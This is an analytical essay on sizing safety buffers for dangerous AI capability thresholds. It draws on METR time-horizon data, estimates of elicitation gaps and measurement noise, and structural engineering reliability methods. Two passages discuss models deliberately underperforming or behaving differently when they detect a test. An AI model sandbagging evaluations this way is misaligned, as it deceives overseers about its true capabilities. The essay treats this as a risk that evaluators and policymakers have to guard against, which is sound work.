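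Even the measurements are hard to compare. GovAI found that developers test for biological risks with different methods and baselines and report the results in different formats. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the choices behind each safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. If the list included the safety margin, regulators could see which developers leave the largest margins, though they would still need another way to judge how large a margin is enough.

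## How large are growth, elicitation gaps and measurement noise?

Structural engineers set their safety factors by surveying loads and breaking beams. AI evaluators have less data, but they now have some on how fast models improve, how much ability a test can miss, and how far chance can shift a result.

Most of these data use a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need, so a model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The tasks come from software and AI research, so a threshold for biological weapons would need separate data.

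### Growth from one model to the next

Unlike the American bridge code, an AI buffer has to allow for growth, because models improve so quickly.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In January, METR (2026) added longer tasks and found the same long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

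| Period | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.9x | 3.6x |
| 2024 | 185 days | 2.0x | 3.9x |
| January–August 2025 | 135 days | 2.6x | 6.5x |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2x | 10x |

The two figures for 2024, four months and 185 days, are far apart because only a few leading models come out each year.

A separate METR study examined progress inside Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that the company's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar speed-up on Anthropic's own benchmark index. Outsiders can't check much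 of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace becomes wider once growth compounds. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months. If that is twice the old pace, they would grow 2.1-fold at 1.3 times the old pace and 5.7-fold at 3 times.

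The research group Epoch AI instead tracks growth by merging many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at about 14 points a year. In November it reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the September rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index draws on more benchmarks than the time horizon but is harder to interpret, because nothing outside the benchmarks fixes its scale. A developer could convert a seven-point gap into half a year of progress, but couldn't use it to list what the model can't yet do.

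Growth may also be slower outside software. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers can train on the results. It found no acceleration on a fourth benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data, which is too little to rule one out.

### How well did past trends predict later models?

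In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. Doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours for public models, nearly four times as much, even though they used new and harder tasks. Doubling every four months, which METR had mentioned only as a possibility, would have given 32 hours. Anyone who sized a buffer from the seven-month trend, which had better support, would have made it too small by a factor of about 1.5 for each six months.

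Individual forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is much closer to the first forecast than to the second, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

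ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, and it did not arrive by then. A forum post of early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated growth of about tenfold a year, which is the same as a doubling every 3.6 months, but expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared.

Longer-range forecasts have moved even more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. In August 2026, the member who expected this soonest gave even odds of it happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that by November, METR's findings at Anthropic had led all the group's members to expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

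### Improvement of a model already tested

All of these trends compare new models with older ones. If a developer tests every new model before using it, most of that growth happens between one model's test and the next, so the buffer has to cover only improvements to the tested model, such as further fine-tuning or better tools. But if the buffer is meant to give early warning, so that safeguards are ready when the next model arrives, it has to cover both kinds of growth.

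There is much less evidence about the tested model. Anthropic's informal estimate, mentioned earlier, works out at a 1.7-fold gain in effective compute over six months. The forum user dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two internal models on METR's chart of Anthropic's index had the same dates as public ones, and guessed that each pair shared its original training. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. On METR's trend, three weeks would add about 14 percent to the time horizon. Two pairs are too few to support an allowance, especially when their shared training is a guess, but a developer could easily produce better data by retesting its old models every few months.

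### What testers fail to draw out

The most careful experiment on elicitation is now old. In 2024, METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a small web server or answering research questions. Each version ran inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model take a series of actions.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before fine-tuning, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
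| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's best tools and scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's fine-tuning made the larger difference, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then improved the instructions, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes together added 8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a tester can also accidentally underestimate a model's ability.

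METR thought its figures could be too high, because it had chosen tasks of a suitable difficulty for these models, which exaggerates differences between them, and had spent only a day or two on the version without fine-tuning. It thought they could also be too low, because it lacked full access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried. In addition, few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities.

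To compare the 8 points with the growth figures, one can convert them into a time horizon. METR's model of success is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × ln(time horizon / task length)

where p is the chance of success and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.6 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 percent, which gives a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a rise from 30 to 38 percent on the same tasks corresponds to a horizon 1.8 times as long. METR's error margins allow anything from no gain to about threefold. The slope comes from a much later model on different tasks, so only the rough size means anything.

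An earlier review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), found larger gains. It expressed published improvements from tools, prompting, scaffolds and similar techniques as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5x and some more than 20x, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Researchers tend to publish the techniques that work, on the tasks where they work best, so these gains are probably larger than those a tester should expect to have missed on a typical task. A safety margin may still need to cover the largest gains, because a determined attacker would look for them.

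Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, divide the gains that don't come from a better base model into three main kinds:

- Inference gain comes from letting the model compute for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.
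- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw of the kind attackers prize.
- Asset gain comes from things the testers don't have, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite a result from the 2023 review in which specialised data was worth a thousandfold increase in training compute.

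These examples don't give an average size for the elicitation gap. Goemans and colleagues call for better ways to measure such gains. They also argue that simple tools now add less than they used to, because the models are already competent, while complex systems of agents can add more. METR's small gain in 2024 may therefore understate what a skilled team could achieve today.

They suggest making the gap easier to size by asking only what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A tester could then give a team three months and a criminal group's budget, and measure how far it improved on the original result. Testers would still be mostly unable to measure asset gain, because few can get access to assets such as a classified database.

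A model may also do worse on purpose, or behave differently, when it recognises it is being tested. A larger budget doesn't reliably remove this problem, and a good score with a new scaffold doesn't rule it out.

### How much chance affects a result

METR publishes unusually thorough error estimates for its time horizons. The task suite it used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, and each model usually attempted each task eight times. To get an interval, METR randomly samples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, allowing repeats at every step, and refits the curve. It does this many times and uses the spread of the resulting horizons as the interval.

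In a March review of its own assumptions, METR (2026) reported that these intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction and are wider for the best models. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the 5 hours estimated for the previous model, so part of the jump that contradicted Cotra's forecast could have been due to chance.

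The interval is so wide because very few tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. Cotra counted 19 that would take a person more than eight hours. If a model's true success rate on tasks like these is 50 percent, its measured rate on 19 of them will vary between roughly 27 and 73 percent. A few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15 percent of its tasks that are public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few research tasks that suit this model.

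More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help. If the attempts were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would expect a model to pass all or fail all of its attempts at a given task about 60 percent of the time. In METR's data for 26 models, this happened 83 percent of the time. When repeated attempts have a correlation ρ, n of them are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, eight attempts are worth 1.8 and eighty are worth just under 2. An engineer who keeps drilling cores from one batch of concrete has the same problem.

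### Errors that more attempts do not reduce

Some errors affect every attempt in the same way, and the best documented are errors in the human times. METR typically timed about four people on each task, but for 29 percent of tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January version, METR had measured human times for only five. It calculates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four.

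When task lengths are measured with noise, the longest are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting the people who failed a task, whom METR ignores, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The two corrections partly cancel, but nobody has yet made both in one analysis.

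ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. The distance to a threshold also stays the same if the threshold is a number of hours on the same tasks. The same cancellation protected the American load factors of 1980 from bad statistics. It does not work for a threshold defined by real events, such as replacing a company's researchers.

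The choice of curve introduces a further error. When METR rescored Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its calculated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its few failures on those easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and lengthened the calculated horizon. Other reasonable curves lower the horizon by up to 35 percent. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A buffer of a fixed factor would therefore give less protection in some parts of the scale than in others.

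Grading can also go wrong. A program scores each attempt, and a mistake in the program will probably recur every time it runs. METR removed some flawed tasks in its January update.

The largest possible bias comes from the difference between test tasks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the projection, which converts one benchmark scale into another. Overestimating horizons makes models look more dangerous than they are, which adds a safety margin. Like the margin in the German snow maps, it is hidden, and a more realistic test would remove it.

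### The sizes side by side

The figures below are factors, so "2x" means a doubling. They use two units because developers have stated their buffers in effective compute, while the best measurements are in time horizons. The spreads are rough ranges of different kinds, and only those for chance error are statistical intervals.

| Source | Unit | Best estimate | Spread | What reduces it | Quality of evidence |
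|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: new models, six months | time horizon | 3.2x | about 2x to 6x | more frequent tests | fair for software, weak elsewhere |
| Growth: a model already tested, six months | effective compute | 1.7x | unknown | retesting after upgrades | weak; one developer's informal estimate |
| Elicitation gap after competent fine-tuning | time horizon | 1.8x | 1x to 3x | more effort and fuller access for testers | weak; one experiment from 2024 |
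| Elicitation gap: a single strong technique | training compute | 5x or more | above 20x for some; 1,000x for special data | trying known techniques before release | weak; published successes up to 2023 |
| Noise: chance | time horizon | no shift on average | 2x either way; 5.3 to 66 hours around 12 for Opus 4.6 | more long tasks | good |
| Noise: bias from human times | time horizon | unclear; corrections of −30% and +28 to +47% | up to 2.3x either way | timing more people, counting failures | fair |

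## A worked split of an AI capability buffer

The estimates for growth, elicitation and noise are rough, but good enough to try a structural engineer's calculation on an AI buffer. The example is an illustration, not a recommendation. Only its average growth rate comes from measurements, and the other inputs are assumptions.

Nobody appears to have published a buffer divided into separately sized allowances. The closest precedent, the example protocol from METR (2024), sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluator adds up a model's success rates across the levels to get L, and converts L into a score of 4ᴸ/60 hours. A model with success rates of 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent, from the easiest level up, has an L of 3.34 and a score of 1.7 hours. The developer then raises this score to allow for further scaling and elicitation, and compares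 the result with its thresholds. METR left open how large these adjustments should be and how to combine them.

Other proposals rely on a single number. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) uses a safety factor of 3 on a bridge's steel beams as a model for safety margins around an AI agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes current practice as a single buffer, measured in effective compute or in months.

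### The threshold as strength, the model as load

A beam is safe if its resistance exceeds the load effect. For an AI model, the capability threshold takes the place of the resistance, and the load effect is the ability the model or its successor could have by the next assessment. This ability is the sum of the measured ability, growth (G), the ability that testers failed to draw out (E), and measurement error (N).

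Growth and errors multiply. If testers see only half of a model's time horizon, and the horizon then doubles, the true figure is four times the measured one. Counting in doublings turns this multiplication into addition. The buffer, B, is

B = log₂(threshold / measured time horizon)

and the model crosses the threshold unnoticed if G + E + N is greater than B. Doublings are an uneven unit for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range, at least as far as METR's tasks go.

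With six months between assessments, the inputs in doublings are:

| Source | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.67 | 0.4 |
| Elicitation gap | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.4 |

The average growth over six months is about 1.67 doublings, based on the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Its standard deviation is close to the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast of January 2026, which had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A normal curve through those points has a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings over almost a year, or about 0.44 over six months if the uncertainty is mainly about the pace of growth.

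The other inputs are slightly optimistic. An elicitation gap of 0.7 doublings is a factor of 1.6, compared with the 1.8 derived from METR's experiment on GPT-4. A standard deviation of 0.4 doublings for noise gives a 95 percent interval that extends by a factor of 1.7 in either direction, while METR's intervals often extend by a factor of 2.

### Seventeenfold, in three parts

Suppose the three sources are independent and normally distributed, and that the developer accepts a 1 percent chance of an unnoticed crossing, which corresponds to a β of 2.33.

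1. The averages add up to 2.37 doublings. A buffer of this size would fail half the time.
2. The combined standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.755.
3. The extra margin is 2.33 × 0.755 = 1.76 doublings.
4. The buffer is 2.37 + 1.76 = 4.13 doublings, a factor of about 17.

Each source's share of the extra margin is its share of the variance, which is its squared sensitivity factor.

| Source | Average | Extra margin | Allowance | As a factor |
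|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.67 | 0.49 | 2.16 | 4.5x |
| Elicitation gap | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 2.8x |
| Noise | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.4x |
| Total, before rounding | 2.37 | 1.76 | 4.13 | 17x |

If the threshold were 2,000 hours, about a year of an expert's work, the alarm would go off at a measured horizon of about 115 hours. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. At the same pace, they would reach 115 hours in seven or eight months.

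The 1 percent chance applies to a model just below the alarm level. For a model at half the alarm level, the chance is about 1 in 8,000. The calculation assumes that safeguards are ready as soon as the next assessment begins. If testing the model and installing the safeguards take another two months, average growth adds 0.56 doublings, and the buffer has to be about one and a half times as large.

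A more cautious developer might cover each source separately at 1 percent and add the results. That gives 2.60 + 1.87 + 0.93 = 5.4 doublings, a factor of 42. The alarm would go off at 48 hours, between four and five months earlier, and the real chance of an unnoticed crossing would be about 3 in 100,000. Adding the margins this way is a mistake because the three sources are unlikely to all be at their worst together, just as an office is unlikely to have its fullest floors during its worst storm.

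### When growth and elicitation rise together

Independence is a doubtful assumption here, because new tools and fine-tuning methods improve the next model and also let people get more out of the current one. If growth is faster than expected, the elicitation gap is probably larger too.

With a correlation of 0.6 between the two, the variance increases by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. The combined standard deviation becomes 0.9 and the buffer 4.5 doublings, a factor of 22. A developer that kept the 17-fold buffer would face a 2.5 percent chance of an unnoticed crossing instead of 1 percent. The 0.6 is a guess. In the worst case, all three sources would always move together, their standard deviations would add up, and the developer would need the 42-fold buffer.

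Errors can also persist from one assessment to the next, since a team that overlooks a useful technique in January will probably overlook it in July. Frequent testing therefore does less to catch elicitation failures than to limit capability growth between tests. Two developers that hire the same evaluator may also miss the same ability.

### What better evidence saves

Testing every three months halves the average growth between assessments to 0.83 doublings. If the uncertainty is about the growth rate, it also halves the standard deviation to 0.2. The buffer falls to 3.1 doublings, a factor of about 9. But there are now twice as many chances a year to miss a crossing, so a fair comparison allows only a 0.5 percent probability of a miss for each.

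| Change | Buffer in doublings | As a factor | Alarm comes later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.13 | 17x | – |
| Assess every three months, same yearly risk | 3.26 | 10x | 3.1 months |
| Halve the doubt about the elicitation gap | 3.81 | 14x | 1.1 months |
| Halve the noise | 3.93 | 15x | 0.7 months |

Three more months before expensive safeguards are due could be worth a great deal to a developer, probably more than the additional tests cost. The obstacle is staff time, which is why Anthropic moved away from testing every three months.

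Better elicitation helps the developer only by reducing uncertainty about how much ability testers still miss. If testers find half a doubling of ability that they used to miss, the average gap shrinks by half a doubling, but the measured score rises by the same amount, so the alarm goes off no later than before.

Money spent on longer tasks has already reduced the noise once. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new tasks lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. With the noise set to match those bounds and the other inputs unchanged, the buffer would fall from 40-fold to 22-fold. But the new tasks were too easy to measure the next model as precisely. Its upper bound was 5.5 times the best estimate, which would require a 50-fold buffer.

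### Why split the buffer at all

A single 17-fold buffer would give the same protection when first calculated, but splitting it helps when the evidence changes. Each allowance can have an owner who knows the subject, just as the American steel and concrete committees kept control of their own resistance factors. The people who plan a developer's training runs can be responsible for forecasting growth, the testing team for the elicitation gap, and the people who build the tasks for the noise.

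The owners would have to defend their numbers, which they seldom do at present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 50 percent for justifying that its testers try as hard as an attacker would. The company had promised intensive elicitation but had not shown that it was enough. Outsiders can test an allowance of 1.5 doublings against what people later get the model to do.

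A split also shows which findings matter. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's public data and found that uncertainty about the human completion times widens the intervals around time horizons by 14 percent. In the example, this raises the buffer only from 4.13 to 4.20 doublings, so the developer could accept the correction and focus on other uncertainties.

If Anthropic had set separate allowances for growth and elicitation, it would not have had to drop its whole sixfold figure. It could have kept the growth allowance, which it had reasonable data on, and marked the elicitation allowance as provisional.

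### A short record and a changing trend

AI developers have only a few years of models to calibrate against, whereas structural engineers had decades of buildings. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) calls current safety frameworks grossly inadequate and machine learning an immature industry.

AI evaluators can measure capability growth and elicitation gaps without waiting for a disaster, just as the American researchers measured loads and strengths instead of counting collapses, so the gap between the two fields is smaller than it looks. But the Americans based their target reliability on buildings that the public had long accepted, and AI has no such record.

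Changing trends are a more serious problem. A buffer based on the seven-month doubling time of March 2025 would have had a growth allowance of 1.35 doublings, slightly less than the 1.4 that the best models gained every six months until November 2026. The rest of the buffer would probably have covered the difference.

A larger change, such as the doubling time falling from 3.6 months to 1.8, would raise the chance of crossing unnoticed with a 17-fold buffer from 1 percent to 45 percent. The doubling time could fall this much if AI speeds up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic has not yet run into a shortage of computing power, though one could still slow progress later.

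Widening the growth allowance enough to cover a sudden doubling of the pace would be burdensome. It is easier for a developer to track its models during training and bring the next assessment forward once growth has used up the allowance, rather than wait for the scheduled date.

### Tails, thresholds and hidden ability

The example assumes normal distributions, and nobody has the data to check that assumption far from the average. How much this matters depends on the target. Suppose the total error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. This distribution produces extreme values far more often.

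| Accepted chance of an unnoticed crossing | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17x | 20x |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26x | 113x |

The choice hardly matters at a target of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 1,000 it matters more than anything the evaluators measured. A developer that wants the stricter target can't honestly claim that raising β achieves it.

The elicitation gap is also lopsided, since testers usually miss ability instead of inventing it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat a test result as a lower bound, the most dangerous thing that testers saw the model do. In the simplest version of their model, tests detect ability at a constant rate r per doubling. The chance of missing at least the top d doublings is then

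exp(−r × d)

and the average gap is 1/r. If the average is 0.7 doublings, the chance of missing more than two doublings is about 6 percent, compared with 0.5 percent under the normal curve. With this distribution for the elicitation gap, the buffer rises to 5.1 doublings, or 35-fold.

The threshold itself may be in the wrong place, because nobody knows exactly how long a time horizon a model needs before it can cause a catastrophe. If this uncertainty has a standard deviation of one doubling, it accounts for 64 percent of the variance, and the buffer becomes 39-fold. Research on what attackers need would then be worth more than better tests.

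*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that a capability is not a hazard in the safety engineer's sense because safety depends on where and how people use a system. This is fair criticism of any policy that treats a threshold as proof of safety. A buffer only reduces the chance that a model passes the threshold unnoticed, and someone still has to show that the threshold is sensible.

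Unlike beams, models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in a publication. If there is a 5 percent chance that a model is hiding five doublings of ability, the chance of an unnoticed crossing rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, and the buffer would have to be 256-fold to bring it back to 1 percent.

No developer would accept such a buffer, and it would protect only against a model that hides exactly that much. Deliberate underperformance is more like a missing bolt than a weak batch of steel. Engineers deal with missing bolts by inspection, and testers also need separate checks, such as fine-tuning the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. If those checks are poor, the 1 percent figure means very little.

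### Choosing the 1 percent

No regulator has said what chance of an unnoticed crossing is acceptable. METR's protocol gave the example that each developer should impose less than a 1 percent risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, which might require less than 0.1 percent for the next few increases in scale. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compares targets across several fields, including American structural design, and notes that most demand very high reliability even though the stakes are much smaller than human extinction.

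However, an unnoticed threshold crossing may not lead to catastrophe. If one in ten did, a 1 percent chance of an unnoticed crossing in each six-month period would mean a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in that period. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 2 percent, twice METR's example figure for a developer's lifetime.

A stricter target enlarges the buffer less than one might expect. Under the normal assumption, a 10 percent target requires a 10-fold buffer. Tightening the target to 1 percent moves the alarm about three months earlier, and going to 0.1 percent adds another two. A regulator could compare those months of delay with the harm they might prevent, as code committees compare the cost of steel with the losses from a collapse.

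Critics would probably object most often that such a calculation is falsely precise. The objection would be fair if a developer announced a "17-fold safety margin", since the variations above run from about 10-fold to more than 100-fold. But a single buffer based on judgment is just as uncertain and makes less of that uncertainty visible. A developer could publish the range with the assumption behind each end. With these inputs, a sixfold buffer in time horizon would fail 39 percent of the time. This result cannot be used to judge Anthropic's old policy, which measured its buffer in effective compute, but it shows that a factor means little unless the developer states what it has to cover.

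### Scoring old assessments

A first calibration could start with models that developers have already assessed. For each one, an evaluator would record the measured time horizon and then find out:

- the best horizon that anyone later got from the same model on the same tasks, which gives the elicitation gap
- the horizon of the developer's best model at the next assessment, which gives the growth
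- the horizon of the original model on a fresh set of tasks, which gives the noise

The evaluator would convert each ratio into doublings and calculate their average and standard deviation. Keeping the three results for each model together would also let the evaluator estimate the correlation instead of guessing 0.6.

With only a few assessments, the evaluator would need a larger multiplier than 2.33, for the same reason that an engineer subtracts more after three tests than after ten. Suppose the total error in past assessments had the average and standard deviation of the example. The buffer for a 1 percent chance would be:

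| Past assessments | Multiplier | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.04 | 347x |
| 5 | 4.10 | 44x |
| 10 | 2.96 | 24x |
| 30 | 2.50 | 19x |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | 17x |

Even ten assessments would be useful, and the largest developers may have that many. But the assessments would have to be reasonably independent. Five models released within a year share many training methods, so together they provide little evidence about what happens when those methods change.

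Some comparisons already exist. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier scored the same model at 0.51. On one set of cyber tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's success rate from 5 to 100 percent. The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, so their average would exaggerate the usual gap. Still, even a rise from 5 to 50 percent would be about seven doublings, using the slope that converted METR's GPT-4 results earlier. An allowance of 1.5 therefore makes sense only if the testers are competent, just as the Eurocodes assume skilled builders.

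The companies hold the best data. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. But a calibration would need only three ratios per model, which would reveal little about how anyone trains a model if a trusted outsider pooled them across developers.

### One large buffer, a risk threshold or a safety case

The simplest alternative is a single generous margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, for example, setting a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. It also recommends larger samples when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold.

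One large buffer is easy to explain and doesn't require data that nobody has, but people rarely know whether it is large. If "halfway" meant half the time horizon, the margin would be one doubling, and average growth would use it up in 3.6 months. A single large buffer is still a sensible choice for biological weapons, where there is no equivalent of the time horizon and little to calculate with.

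Another option is to set a limit on risk instead of capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expected harm as the measure for misuse and proposes using risk models to help set capability thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the idea to cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

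This approach accounts for factors that a capability buffer leaves out, such as whether a developer releases the model openly or only to trusted customers. It also shows why harm can rise faster than ability. If an attack has four stages and each succeeds half the time, 6 percent of attacks succeed. If each stage succeeds 60 percent of the time, 13 percent of attacks succeed, which is more than double.

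The numbers are much harder to get. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative and anchor them to a worldwide damage estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities and update them all as evidence arrives. The paper works through phishing as an example but does not propose a final threshold.

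A developer could use a risk model to set the threshold, perhaps once a year, and a capability buffer to keep its AI models a known distance below that threshold between assessments. Structural engineering divides the work in much the same way, with committees calculating reliability and designers using the resulting factors.

A safety case is broader still. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include evidence that doesn't belong in a buffer, such as how well the developer monitors its models or how quickly it can shut one down. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control to consider how this kind of assurance could support AI safety frameworks.

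A split buffer still depends on the same weak measurements. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case for a company, RobotCorp, that borrows Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. An earlier analysis found that the tests behind this argument only weakly supported its stronger claims. The RobotCorp case was also too immature for anyone to state how much doubt remained. A split buffer could supply one part of such a case, the claim that a model will stay below a threshold until the next assessment, and give a number for the doubt that remains about that claim.
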